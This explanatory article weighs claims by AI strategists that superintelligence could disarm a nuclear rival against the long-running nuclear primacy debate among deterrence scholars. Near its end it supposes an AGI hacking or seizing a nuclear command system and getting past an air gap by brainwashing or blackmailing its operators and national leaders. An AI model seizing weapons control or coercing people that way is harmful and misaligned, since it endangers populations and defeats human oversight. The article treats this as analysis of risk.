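# Nuclear strategists' critiques of claims that superintelligence can disarm rivals

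## What do AI strategists claim, and what would disarming a nuclear rival take?

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an adversary from attacking, or from other unwelcome acts, by threatening nuclear retaliation. Since 2024, several writers on AI strategy have argued that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could remove that threat. They say the first state to build it might find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, block the order to fire them, or shoot them down in flight. Scholars of nuclear deterrence, and people who draw on their work, mostly doubt this. They think these writers underestimate how many ways a threatened state has to protect its weapons and how few need to get through.

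Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed the stakes in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks. He argued that while deterrence lasts, even a state that AI has made far richer and better armed cannot simply impose its will on a nuclear rival. But if AI undermines deterrence, the leading state could threaten and coerce its adversaries with little to restrain it.

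### What retaliation protects

To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would have to eliminate its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing a nuclear attack. A large arsenal doesn't guarantee this capability, since a thousand warheads parked at one airfield would make a tempting target. A few dozen that nobody can find may be enough to deter an attack. When two states both have second-strike capability, each can destroy the other's cities whoever strikes first, a condition called mutual vulnerability or mutual assured destruction. Nikita Lalwani, Winter-Levy's co-author, said in the same interview that striking first is then suicidal.

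Strategists derive a larger thesis from this condition, the nuclear revolution, which holds that mutual vulnerability makes it nearly impossible to conquer a nuclear state, whatever the balance of other forces. The political scientist James Fearon restates it for the AI debate in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. Fearon follows Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) in attributing the revolution to a state's ability to deliver nuclear weapons onto an enemy's population without first defeating its army, rather than to the size of the explosion, which people tend to credit.

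Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a minuscule economy and less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's. Before 1945 such a country would have needed a great-power ally to survive a determined attack by a major power. Fearon judges that nuclear weapons make North Korea quite secure against invasion without one. Winter-Levy similarly argues that the United States and South Korea together have roughly a thousandfold economic advantage over the North, yet cannot make it do much that it does not want to do.

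None of this guarantees peace. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side can win even if it cares less about the stakes. He compares conflict between nuclear states to an auction. The side that is losing on the ground can still raise its bid, by running a higher risk of nuclear escalation or by using a few weapons, so the outcome depends heavily on who cares more. AI strategists have in view a state that could disarm its rival. That state could again win by being stronger, even if it cared less, and it alone would still have nuclear weapons.

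### Where the weapons sit

A state's ability to launch a second strike depends on how it bases its weapons. Silos are underground launch tubes whose locations an attacker knows. They are protected by being hardened and numerous, so the attacker has to use at least one accurate warhead on each. Submarines rely on concealment. Seawater is almost opaque to radar, so searchers have to rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. However, *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), an article on the growing vulnerability of second-strike forces, points out that sending launch orders to a submerged submarine has always been difficult, and that Moscow and Beijing can more easily reach their units on land.

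Many of those units are mobile launchers, large trucks that carry missiles along roads and between hiding places. Bombers are easy targets on a runway, but a state can disperse them or keep some in the air. The United States has silos, submarines and bombers, which strategists call the triad. Unlike Russia and China, it has no road-mobile launchers. Winter-Levy says this is because Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles being driven around their cities. Britain has only submarines.

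A nuclear force that combines submarines, silos and mobile launchers is hard to disarm because each part is vulnerable to a different kind of attack. A sensor that found every submarine would leave the silos untouched, and a warhead accurate enough to destroy a silo is useless against a mobile launcher that has already moved. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, and a single breakthrough in undersea detection would threaten its whole deterrent, so whether AI can disarm a nuclear state may well depend on the state.

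Experts have never agreed on how safe hidden nuclear forces are. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued that American intelligence had tracked submarines and mobile missiles far better than most analysts would believe. Their work was part of a long debate over nuclear primacy, a state's ability to disarm its nuclear rivals by striking first. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) described a growing American ability to attack other states' mobile deterrent forces and counted AI among the causes. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) warn that a combination of new technologies could make it possible to track submarines, mobile launchers and bombers persistently, which would weaken deterrence and set off an arms race. So the idea that better sensors and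 computers erode concealment did not originate with people who forecast superintelligence, but they go further by claiming that a rival's deterrent could be eliminated, not just weakened.

### Three ways to escape retaliation

Lalwani identifies three possible ways to defeat a rival's second strike: destroy the weapons, disable the system that orders their use, or intercept what the rival launches.

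A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. If it leaves the victim unable to retaliate, it is called a splendid first strike. The attacker must find every submarine, launcher, bomber and hidden store of warheads, track those that move, and hit them all almost simultaneously, since any that survive could be used to retaliate. In most unclassified models of such a strike, Winter-Levy said, the attacker finds a mobile launcher and then bombards the area around it with nuclear warheads. One way AI could help is by improving tracking, which would shrink that area and reduce the number of warheads needed. But disarming a rival this way would still mean launching hundreds, perhaps thousands, of nuclear weapons at it.

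Command and control (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to decide on and order nuclear use. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in the American version, including infrared satellites that watch for launches, ground radars, fixed and mobile command centres, and the links that carry orders to the forces. An attacker might blind the sensors, cut the links or corrupt the software. Fearon points out that however good the hacking is, the weapons are still there. Paralysis is temporary, and unless the attacker uses the time to destroy the forces or overthrow the government, the victim restores its communications and can then retaliate. Winter-Levy likewise sees a cyberattack as a way to gain time for the rest of the operation.

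Interception happens after launch, so the defender does not have to find anything in advance. But for most land-based missiles fired between the United States and Russia or China, the defender has less than half an hour to detect the launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at twenty times the speed of sound, predict their paths and hit them.

These methods can support one another, so a critic who rebuts each one separately may underestimate their combined effect. If a rival has 1,000 warheads, an attack that destroys 90 per cent leaves 100, and a defence that stops 90 per cent of those lets 10 through. Together, two imperfect measures cut the number of warheads that get through by a factor of a hundred. The blogger pimpale uses this reasoning in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* to argue that missile defence would let an attacker tolerate an imperfect first strike.

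This calculation is too favourable to the attacker, though, because it assumes that each warhead survives or is destroyed independently. Warheads on the same submarine survive or are destroyed together. If one submarine carrying 200 warheads escapes, the same defence would let 20 of them through. Some strategists would call even ten warheads hitting ten cities a success for damage limitation (the policy of reducing, without eliminating, the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do), while others would call it a catastrophe no government would accept.

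### Aschenbrenner's claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, before publishing the book-length *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. According to Lawfare, he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans) as soon as 2027, and was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. Writers at the Institute for Law & AI say they remain unsure how AGI would affect nuclear deterrence, and count him among the few who have explicitly addressed the question.

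Aschenbrenner's nuclear passage comes at the end of a more general argument about military power, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, each better than the best human, and that they would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. To show how much a technical lead matters, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and had 292 dead, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and had 20,000 to 50,000 dead. He concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

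Up to this point he is arguing: there are premises, a historical case and an inference. Then he extends the conclusion to nuclear weapons, and the argument thins out. It "seems likely", he writes, that the advantage would be "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". Several mechanisms follow, nearly all introduced with "could":

- Better sensor networks and analysis could locate the quietest submarines now in service, and mobile launchers too.
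- Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines to find, sabotage and "decapitate" the nuclear forces.
- Better sensors and targeting could greatly improve missile defence, and, if robots multiply industrial output, factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile.
- Some wholly new science might do the job, for example by deactivating all the weapons remotely.

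After this list, Aschenbrenner moves from "could" to "would" without explaining why. He writes that it "would simply be no contest" and that the leader could obliterate a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties". Two of his methods target the forces themselves. Sensors would find submarines, but he does not say what would then sink them all at once, and the drones seem to be meant for use on land. He hardly mentions command and control by name. He does expect superhuman hacking that could "shut down pre-superintelligence militaries", and drone swarms that threaten every opposing leader with death, but he does not say how either would reach a nuclear command system or what would happen to the weapons afterwards.

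His examples also come from conflicts in which the winner did not need complete success. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the remnants of its army could not destroy an American city, and the loss of those 31 tanks was trivial. For missile defence he cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99 per cent of which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped. That is an excellent result against conventional warheads, but if the remaining three missiles had carried nuclear ones, they could have ruined up to three cities, and his sentence about significant casualties would no longer hold. The Gulf War shows that a large technical lead can win a conventional war with few losses, which hardly any nuclear strategist disputes.

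He also conflates two versions of the claim that have different requirements. In one, the leader has a couple of years and an industrial explosion, with robot factories building billions of drones and millions of interceptors. In the other, a lead of "mere months" might be enough, because the first superintelligent systems would suffice on their own, even before they were broadly deployed. The mechanisms he offers for the fast version are hacking, smaller drone swarms that threaten leaders, and engineered pathogens. It can't include ocean-wide sensor networks or thousands of interceptors per missile, because there would be no time to build them. As the lead gets shorter, the case therefore depends more on cyberattack and intimidation and less on destroying submarines.

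Aschenbrenner acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or "the many frictions that could slow things down", but he answers that no godlike advance is necessary. He also mentions in passing new weapons and defences that "rapidly and repeatedly upend deterrence equilibria". Deterrence can be upended repeatedly only if it recovers in between, so this describes an unstable race between two capable sides, which is considerably easier to defend than "no contest".

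### Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are more careful and say less about how any of it would work. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out that March. They distinguish two kinds of advantage that an AI-designed "superweapon" might give. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. Their examples of weapons that could do this are a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices, and next-generation drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance and leave its rivals subject to its will.

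People on both sides of the debate often lose this distinction. Much of what makes superintelligence sound militarily overwhelming belongs under subnuclear dominance. A rival whose power grid has failed has suffered terribly, but it can still retaliate if its submarines are at sea. Whether a state could coerce a nuclear power in that way is a separate question from whether anyone can disarm one. Winter-Levy is sceptical that such coercion would work, given the very mixed record of sanctions and cyber operations against nuclear states.

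Hendrycks and his co-authors list ways superintelligence might produce a strategic monopoly. A "transparent ocean" would reveal the position of nuclear submarines. AIs "might be able to pinpoint" all hardened mobile launchers. AI-generated deceptions could leave a rival unsure of what was happening. An anti-ballistic missile system might eliminate its ability to strike back, and there may be "unknown unknowns". They present all of these as possibilities but don't estimate how likely any of them is, and the only mechanism they offer is that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation.

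There are published reasons to doubt two of the entries. Deception helps the side that is hiding at least as much as the side that is searching, and Lalwani cites the RAND scholar Edward Geist for the view that AI-designed deception could offset gains in surveillance. On missile defence, the same paper's passage on the balance between attack and defence discusses the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme of the 1980s to make nuclear missiles obsolete. The three write that despite heavy investment, an impermeable defence proved unfeasible and offence stayed dominant. Superintelligence might succeed where the programme failed, but they give no particular reason to think it would.

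When Hendrycks spoke to the press, he kept the claim conditional but gave less detail. On a podcast that The Washington Times (2025) wrote up on 21 March, he said that "maybe" a rival with superintelligence would come up with a new anti-ballistic missile system, "which would remove second strike", or would have transparent oceans "so they can find nuclear submarines". He was unsure whether the rival would invent such technology, but he assumed that the invention would undermine deterrence, without discussing whether a missile defence could be built that works against a whole arsenal. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece he and his co-authors wrote for Time, warns of a "monopoly on power" but doesn't explain how the monopolist would deal with a rival's warheads.

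The conditional phrasing suits how they use the idea. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race, and the more complete the winner's dominance, the stronger his case. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to see that a bid for monopoly would provoke sabotage. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and present it as a supplement to mutual assured destruction rather than a replacement. Their argument requires only that a rival government fear a disarming weapon, whether or not one is feasible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, similarly argues that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whatever the engineering reality. Some technical objections therefore don't weaken the proposal, but others still could, because a government that came to think its submarines were safe would have one less reason to attack a data centre.

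Others have repeated the claim just as cautiously. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls it "certainly possible" that superintelligence will produce a wonder weapon that can disable enemy command-and-control systems. It borrows Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's comparison with the Conquistadors and the Aztecs. But the Aztecs, like the Iraqi army, could not retaliate against their attacker's cities.

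### Who counts as a nuclear strategist

The label covers people with different backgrounds. Fearon and Geist write as scholars of conflict and deterrence, and Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) examines in detail whether AI could make a splendid first strike possible. Lalwani is a lawyer who worked on technology competition with China at the White House and, before that, on the American semiconductor programme. Winter-Levy studies AI and national security. Lalwani and Winter-Levy wrote "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" for *Foreign Affairs*. They draw on the deterrence literature more than they add to it, relying on Tom Stefanick for submarines, Thomas MacDonald for mobile launchers and Laura Grego for missile defence. When they agree with a specialist, it may therefore count as one piece of evidence rather than two. Winter-Levy says that AI experts are not experts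 on nuclear weapons, and that the nuclear community does not necessarily keep up with the frontier of AI.

Fearon names both *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* as targets, and he uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence, so their disagreement is not just about definitions. He concludes that it is "not likely" that AGI could produce high confidence in a disarming strike against a state with well-postured nuclear forces. This contradicts Aschenbrenner, who thinks success is likely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say only that it might happen, so their disagreement with Fearon is about policy. Fearon thinks the chance is too small to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks, while they think the mere prospect is enough to make rivals resort to sabotage.

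## What had nuclear strategists already argued about disarming strikes?

Fearon's judgment of "not likely" comes out of a dispute about disarming strikes that strategists were having long before anyone proposed using superintelligence to carry one out. Some of them had concluded that the weapons and computers of 2006 were nearly enough. Their work supports the claim that AI could disarm a rival, because it records periods when supposedly safe forces were vulnerable. It also gives reasons to doubt that claim, since threatened states changed how they built and kept their weapons, and no government ever launched such a strike.

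### A surprise attack on Russia, on paper

In *The End of MAD?* (2006), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States was on the verge of nuclear primacy because its forces had steadily improved since the Cold War, while Russia's had eroded and China was modernising very slowly. Lieber and Press tested the claim with a nuclear exchange model, which assigns attacking warheads to targets, gives each warhead some probability of destroying its target, and counts the targets that survive.

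Lieber and Press modeled an American strike on Russia's long-range nuclear forces on an ordinary peacetime day. They assumed that the submarines were in port, the bombers were on a few runways and the mobile missiles were in their garrisons, and that Russia would launch nothing before the first American warheads landed. In their model, the United States used 2,890 warheads against 799 targets. They concluded that the attack would have "a reasonable chance of success", but that a strike on a Russian arsenal already on alert "would still likely fail".

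That is between three and four warheads per target, and a simple calculation shows why an attacker might need so many. If each of n warheads has a probability p of destroying its target, and failures are independent, the chance that none of N targets survives is (1 − (1 − p)^n)^N. If, for illustration, p is 85 per cent and N is 100, two warheads per target give only a 10 per cent chance that nothing survives. Three give a 71 per cent chance, and four give 95 per cent. Destroying almost everything takes relatively few warheads, and most of the extra ones are needed to eliminate the last two or three survivors.

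Extra warheads don't help with the other assumption, though. If Russia sees the attack coming and launches, the American warheads hit empty silos. *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006), the shorter version published in *Foreign Affairs*, suggested that even a modest or inefficient missile defence might cope with the few warheads and decoys a devastated enemy had left. Pimpale's argument for combining an imperfect strike with an imperfect defence was therefore in print almost two decades before AI strategists used it.

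### Patrols and radars

Pavel Podvig, who keeps a public record of Russia's strategic forces, questioned the evidence for American nuclear primacy in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006). One claim was that Russia had 58 per cent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 per cent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days. Podvig replied that the United States had meanwhile cut its own land-based missiles by half and its missile submarines by 58 per cent. He thought the figures showed both countries retreating from absurd Cold War totals, rather than Russia decaying. Lieber and Press answered in the comments beneath his post that a smaller American arsenal could still be deadlier, and that having fewer Russian targets made a disarming strike easier. They seem to be right on this point, since the percentage cuts don't show whether a strike would work.

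The mobile missiles matter far more. Lieber and Press had dismissed them, arguing that they rarely patrolled. Podvig replied that outsiders knew very little about patrol rates, and cited some evidence that up to a quarter of the missiles were supposed to be in the field in peacetime. He expected Russia to have perhaps 150 land-based missiles by the end of the decade, about half of them mobile. If a quarter of the mobile missiles were in the field, an attacker aiming at garrisons would miss 18 or 19 of them.

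Lieber and Press said they had relied on interviews with a few experts and claimed only that at times no mobile missiles were dispersed. They added that the specialist Bruce Blair had once seen Russia struggle to disperse a single regiment of nine missiles. Whether a first strike would succeed or Russia would retaliate with 19 missiles therefore depended on how many mobile missiles were dispersed, which neither side of the debate could document. An American president would have had better intelligence than either side, but it would have had to be accurate on the day of the strike.

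The two sides also disagreed about whether Russia would have warning of an attack. Lieber and Press believed that the gap in Russia's eastern radar coverage was so wide that Russian leaders probably wouldn't know of an attack until the warheads detonated. In *Nuclear primacy again* (2006), Podvig reported that when he tried to reproduce this result, the Russian radars detected virtually every missile he "launched" from the same places. He noticed that Lieber and Press's map placed the Pechora station north of its real location and gave it a field of view of less than 90 degrees, when he believed the true figure was 110. Even if the gap was real, he argued, a different radar would detect a missile heading from the Pacific to the base at Dombarovskiy about 12 minutes before impact. An attacker who has to count on the other side failing to act in that time is in a weaker position than one who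 arrives undetected, even though 12 minutes is very little time for a government to decide anything.

Podvig agreed that a first-strike capability could be real and dangerous even if nobody in Washington had set out to build it. Lieber and Press said that Podvig's own draft research had reached a very similar conclusion about Russia's peacetime forces. In *Open to question*, his letter to Foreign Affairs, Podvig still insisted that mobile missiles would have a good chance of surviving "if operated properly". The condition is important because, in this exchange, the danger to Russia came mostly from how it ran its forces, which it could change.

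### Opportunity and motive

The journal that had published the full article then printed three more replies in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007). James Wirtz, of the Naval Postgraduate School, wrote the most damaging one. He argued that Russia's forces might be vulnerable in calm times, but no American leader would then have a reason to gamble on a disarming strike. In a crisis a leader might have a reason, but both sides would raise their alert levels and the opportunity would disappear. Russia would need only to move a few mobile missiles out of garrison or send submarines to sea.

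Wirtz also complained that the model's assumptions determined its result. If Russia were given the same advantages, he wrote, the model would show Russian primacy, with only the American submarines at sea surviving. The model also covered only long-range weapons. Russia could still deliver hundreds of tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range ones, meant for use against military forces) on bases and ports in Europe and Japan, where millions might die. Anyone who claims that AI could disarm Russia has to account for those weapons as well, and few lists of silos and submarines include them. Wirtz estimated that the strike itself would probably kill or injure about 25 million people in Russia, a figure he took from the low end of an older estimate for a larger attack.

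Lieber and Press answered some of these criticisms well. They had varied the reliability and accuracy of American weapons, so Wirtz was wrong to say that they assumed perfect ones. Wirtz also suggested that the attack would use up almost the whole arsenal and leave America weaker than Britain or France. Lieber and Press replied that more than 350 deployed strategic warheads would remain ready and over 1,000 would be operational within days.

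They answered the point about alerts by arguing that great powers do not usually leave their forces open to surprise attack, least of all Russia, which remembered June 1941. Russia would therefore try to fix its vulnerability before any crisis. That is a fair reply to Wirtz, who thought Russia could live with the problem for the time being, but it is also awkward for them, because it means that primacy leads Russia to make the repairs that end it. They added that Russia would be wise to act soon. Its submarine crews were losing the skill to evade pursuit and American tracking was improving, so dispersing a few submarines and launchers in a crisis might not be enough in future.

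Lieber and Press described a way round Wirtz's dilemma elsewhere in the same reply, though they didn't present it as an answer to him. In a war over Taiwan, American officials might privately warn China that alerting its strategic forces would bring an immediate disarming strike. The threat would be meant to keep those forces off alert, and so vulnerable. Lieber and Press admitted that this would be very risky. It would also depend on the Americans being able to detect an alert as it began, since the warning would give China a strong reason to disperse its missiles quietly. Better surveillance would make the threat more credible. Supporting such a threat is probably a more realistic use for AI than enabling a surprise attack in peacetime, and it would require much less than perfect knowledge of China's forces.

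### The submarines that weren't hidden

A model of attacks on ports and garrisons doesn't cover weapons that have already dispersed. Most strategists considered those weapons safe because an attacker would struggle to get targeting intelligence on mobile weapons. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green dispute that consensus based on the historical record of American tracking during and after the Cold War.

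The best-known part of that record is the acoustic tracking of Soviet submarines. The US Navy laid lines of hydrophones on the seabed, a network called SOSUS, to detect the submarines' low-frequency noise, and used the detections to send attack submarines after them. In 1969 one of these attack submarines, the USS Lapon, followed a Soviet missile submarine on patrol for 47 days, even though deterrence theory treated such submarines as invulnerable.

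Moscow adapted. From the 1970s its submarines had missiles with enough range to reach America from seas near home, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect the boats. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, spied for the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985 and sold it the keys to coded naval messages. Later Soviet submarines were much quieter. The Americans in turn planned to send their attack submarines into the protected waters. The contest went on for decades without a clear winner.

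People using hydrophones and 1960s computers managed part of what Aschenbrenner attributes to superintelligence. The Lapon followed one Soviet submarine for 47 days, which shows that submarines are not inherently undetectable. But holding every submarine at risk in the same hour is much harder, and Long and Green's claim is comparative. It doesn't mean that an American president could have eliminated every hidden weapon. Hidden forces can also be more vulnerable than their owners believe, and an owner who doesn't know this has no reason to adapt. The adaptations above came after Moscow had learned, or guessed, that its forces were vulnerable.

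### Accuracy and remote sensing

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) extended their case beyond Russia's poor condition to a general trend. They argued that the computer revolution had made hardening less effective by improving accuracy, and concealment less effective by improving remote sensing. On this account, AI would be the next stage of a trend already well under way.

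Hardening protected silos less as warheads became more accurate. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half of the warheads fall, here called c. If a warhead destroys a given silo whenever it lands within a distance r, its chance of success is roughly 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²). When r and c are equal, that chance is 50 per cent. Halving c raises it to 94 per cent. Getting the same improvement from a bigger explosion would require doubling r, which takes a weapon eight times as powerful because r grows only with the cube root of explosive yield.

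The formula also shows the limits of improving accuracy. Once a warhead that arrives is almost sure to destroy its silo, the attacker's remaining problems are missiles that fail in flight and silos whose missiles have already launched, and better guidance helps with neither. Existing weapons may therefore already have much of what intelligence could contribute against fixed targets, so a superintelligence would have to add its advantage against mobile ones. That makes remote sensing the more important half of the 2017 argument for AI. It is also the less certain half, because mobile launchers can respond to better sensors in a way that silos can't respond to better accuracy.

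Lieber and Press did not conclude that deterrence was finished. They wrote that because counterforce technology was changing so fast, countries would need to keep diverse retaliatory forces as a hedge against an adversary's breakthrough. They were also uneasy about disarmament treaties, because improving weapons and cutting stockpiles can each look stabilising alone but together leave an attacker with better weapons and fewer targets. They advised Washington to improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its arsenal. Their article can be cited as evidence that a rival's deterrent could fail, but its advice to keep diverse retaliatory forces applies to that rival too.

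Small nuclear powers are less able to take that advice. *The Standstill Conundrum* points out that Britain and France sized their forces to get through Moscow's missile defences and never tried to match Russia's arsenal. Such small forces make sense only if the weapons survive long enough to be fired. Lieber and Press (2016) wrote that mutual destruction might describe some pairs of nuclear states but not others.

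Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged the 2017 article in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange with its authors, and specialists still disagree about the article's conclusion. War on the Rocks' *Two Myths about Counterforce* argues that Chinese and Russian forces are and will remain survivable enough that striking them first would not meaningfully limit the damage America suffered in a nuclear war. It notes that Franklin Miller, a former senior American official, wants the United States to threaten those same forces. People with much the same public evidence have been drawing opposite conclusions from it for twenty years.

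### China as the test case

Among the major powers, China had the deterrent most likely to be fragile. Tom Sauer, one of the three who replied to Lieber and Press, put the Chinese arsenal at 80 to 130 weapons, only 30 of which had intercontinental range. Raising the alert level could save Russia's forces, but it would not have saved China's. Lieber and Press explained that China's first long-range mobile missile, the DF-31, could reach the continental United States only from a sliver of territory north of Korea, so a searcher would know roughly where to look. China would be able to hide the DF-31A, with its range of 12,000 kilometres, across much more of the country.

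Ten years later, Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, asked whether America should try to keep its ability to destroy most of China's nuclear force. They answered no, even though this goal, known as damage limitation, is easier to achieve than a splendid first strike. They judged it technologically infeasible, thought it would add nothing to the American deterrent, and expected it to worsen relations and raise the risk of nuclear escalation in a crisis. The risk of escalation rises because a government that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to disperse them early or to use them.

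The feasibility argument depends on who would win a long competition. Charles Glaser's summary of it, *Forgoing U.S. Damage-Limitation against China's Nuclear Weapons*, names space-based radar, which could follow mobile launchers, and ballistic missile defence as the technologies the United States would need. He thought neither was likely to preserve a damage-limitation capability if China took appropriate countermeasures and operated its forces well. In *The United States Should Forego a Damage-Limitation Capability Against China* (2016), he called the choice of whether to pursue the capability much less clear-cut than it had been against the Soviet Union, but he expected the competition to favour the ability to retaliate on a large scale.

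Green and Long, who wrote the submarine history, disagreed. In a letter to the same journal, they argued that in an extended arms race American damage limitation was far more technically plausible than Glaser and Fetter had concluded, and could make a vital contribution to American strategy. Both sides expected the hider and the seeker to keep improving but disagreed about which would improve faster, which comes close to the central question about AI. Glaser and Fetter had in mind a China able to field countermeasures as American sensors appeared. AI strategists propose a leader so far ahead that its rival can't respond in time. If they are right, Glaser and Fetter's forecast no longer applies, but their warnings about crisis escalation apply with more force. Green and Long defended only limiting the damage, so their argument doesn't support the claim of "no contest".

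The strongest evidence for fragility seems to come from a Chinese scholar, Wu Riqiang. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified exchange model to examine a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all three cases. Wu reads this as a different theory of deterrence, in which the attacker only has to doubt that the strike would be complete, though an American strategist would call such a force a failed deterrent. In a talk on the same model, Wu (2019) said the results reflected a Chinese philosophy that puts political control of the weapons ahead of their survivability.

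China's early nuclear history is a hard test of this theory. China exploded its first nuclear device in 1964. According to Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty*, the two superpowers did not begin to believe that China had any capacity to retaliate until it deployed a new intermediate-range missile in the mid-1970s, and China's own leaders were not confident until the mid-1980s. For about a decade, two much stronger states faced a nuclear rival that they did not think could hit back, and neither attacked. But the Soviet Union did threaten China with nuclear weapons in 1969. Wu concludes that an attacker's doubt must reach a certain level before it deters threats as well as attacks. The leader in AI might likewise be able to bully a rival whose deterrent looked unreliable without proving that it could destroy that deterrent.

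Wu also thought the United States was highly unlikely to push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity. But in his own model, the deterrent was far from assured even at that level.

China's arsenal has since grown well beyond those numbers. Sauer had predicted that neither Moscow nor Beijing would do much about American primacy, because neither feared an attack and a very small force was enough to deter one. Lieber and Press thought this required "a considerable leap of faith". Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that growing American capabilities could press China to expand its forces or to adopt a posture such as launching on warning, before the attacker's weapons arrive. In May 2023, Lieber and Press (2023) wrote in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* that China was on course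 to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, with the US Department of Defense projecting at least 1,500 by 2035.

The build-up fits their prediction better than Sauer's. It doesn't prove that fear of a disarming strike caused it, since a rising power may want a large arsenal for several reasons. But it made China, once the easiest major power to disarm, a much harder target in under twenty years, without any Chinese breakthrough. A build-up that takes a decade works very well against slowly improving radar satellites, but poorly against a rival whose capabilities change in months.

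### When the United States had primacy

There is one precedent for a state that could disarm its main rival and believed it could. Lieber and Press argue that the United States had nuclear primacy over the Soviet Union during the 1950s. American leaders thought they could probably win a nuclear war without retaliation against their own territory, but they were never certain. The United States lost this advantage in the early 1960s as the Soviet arsenal grew.

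They never used it, and sceptics can fairly cite that as evidence about how leaders behave. But it wasn't simple reluctance. The strategy of the time, as Lieber and Press describe it, was to answer signs of a coming Soviet invasion of Europe with a massive nuclear strike on all the Communist countries. Leaders debated this plan and approved it, and the armed forces built the weapons and trained for it. What was missing was the invasion. During the Berlin crisis of 1961 John F. Kennedy asked his military chiefs whether the United States could still launch a surprise disarming attack without suffering retaliation. A president doesn't ask that about an option he has ruled out. (How much retaliation such leaders would have accepted is a separate dispute.)

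Strategists also dispute whether primacy gave the United States any advantage short of war. Lieber and Press credit it with forcing Nikita Khrushchev to back down repeatedly over Berlin between 1958 and 1961, and again over Cuba in 1962. Jeffrey Lantis objected that it had achieved very little since. After 2001, the United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority over Iraq, Iran and North Korea but could not get any of them to behave as it wished. Lieber and Press replied that most of his examples involved secondary American interests, and that primacy would matter in a crisis over vital ones. It is hard to tell which view is right because there are so few cases, and conventional forces and resolve differed in each.

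But Lieber and Press also note that Soviet accounts suggest Moscow sent missiles to Cuba because it wanted to escape American primacy. The Soviet Union, the weaker state, secretly placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba, within reach of American cities, instead of waiting until it could build enough long-range missiles at home. The two countries came close to nuclear war as a result.

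## Are there limits to what a superintelligence could do?

Soviet leaders in 1962 knew roughly what American missiles and bombers could do, but nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, because none has been built. Describing it as AI that vastly exceeds humans doesn't tell a strategist which military problems it would solve. Fearon considers that description a placeholder rather than a definition. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" (2025), his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he suggests asking instead what a superintelligence could not do, or would struggle to do.

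### AGI Calvinball

Fearon objects to arguments that assume any capability the laws of physics allow. People who argue this way, he writes, can imagine infinitely many threats and have no way to protect against them. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along.

Fearon imagines an AGI that could break into a rival's nuclear command system and disable it or take it over. The rival could respond by air-gapping the system, which means cutting its connections to outside networks. He then supposes that the AGI gets around the air gap by brainwashing or blackmailing the people who run the system, or the country's leaders. Fearon admits he isn't sure what anyone could do about that, but he also isn't sure that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in such a world.

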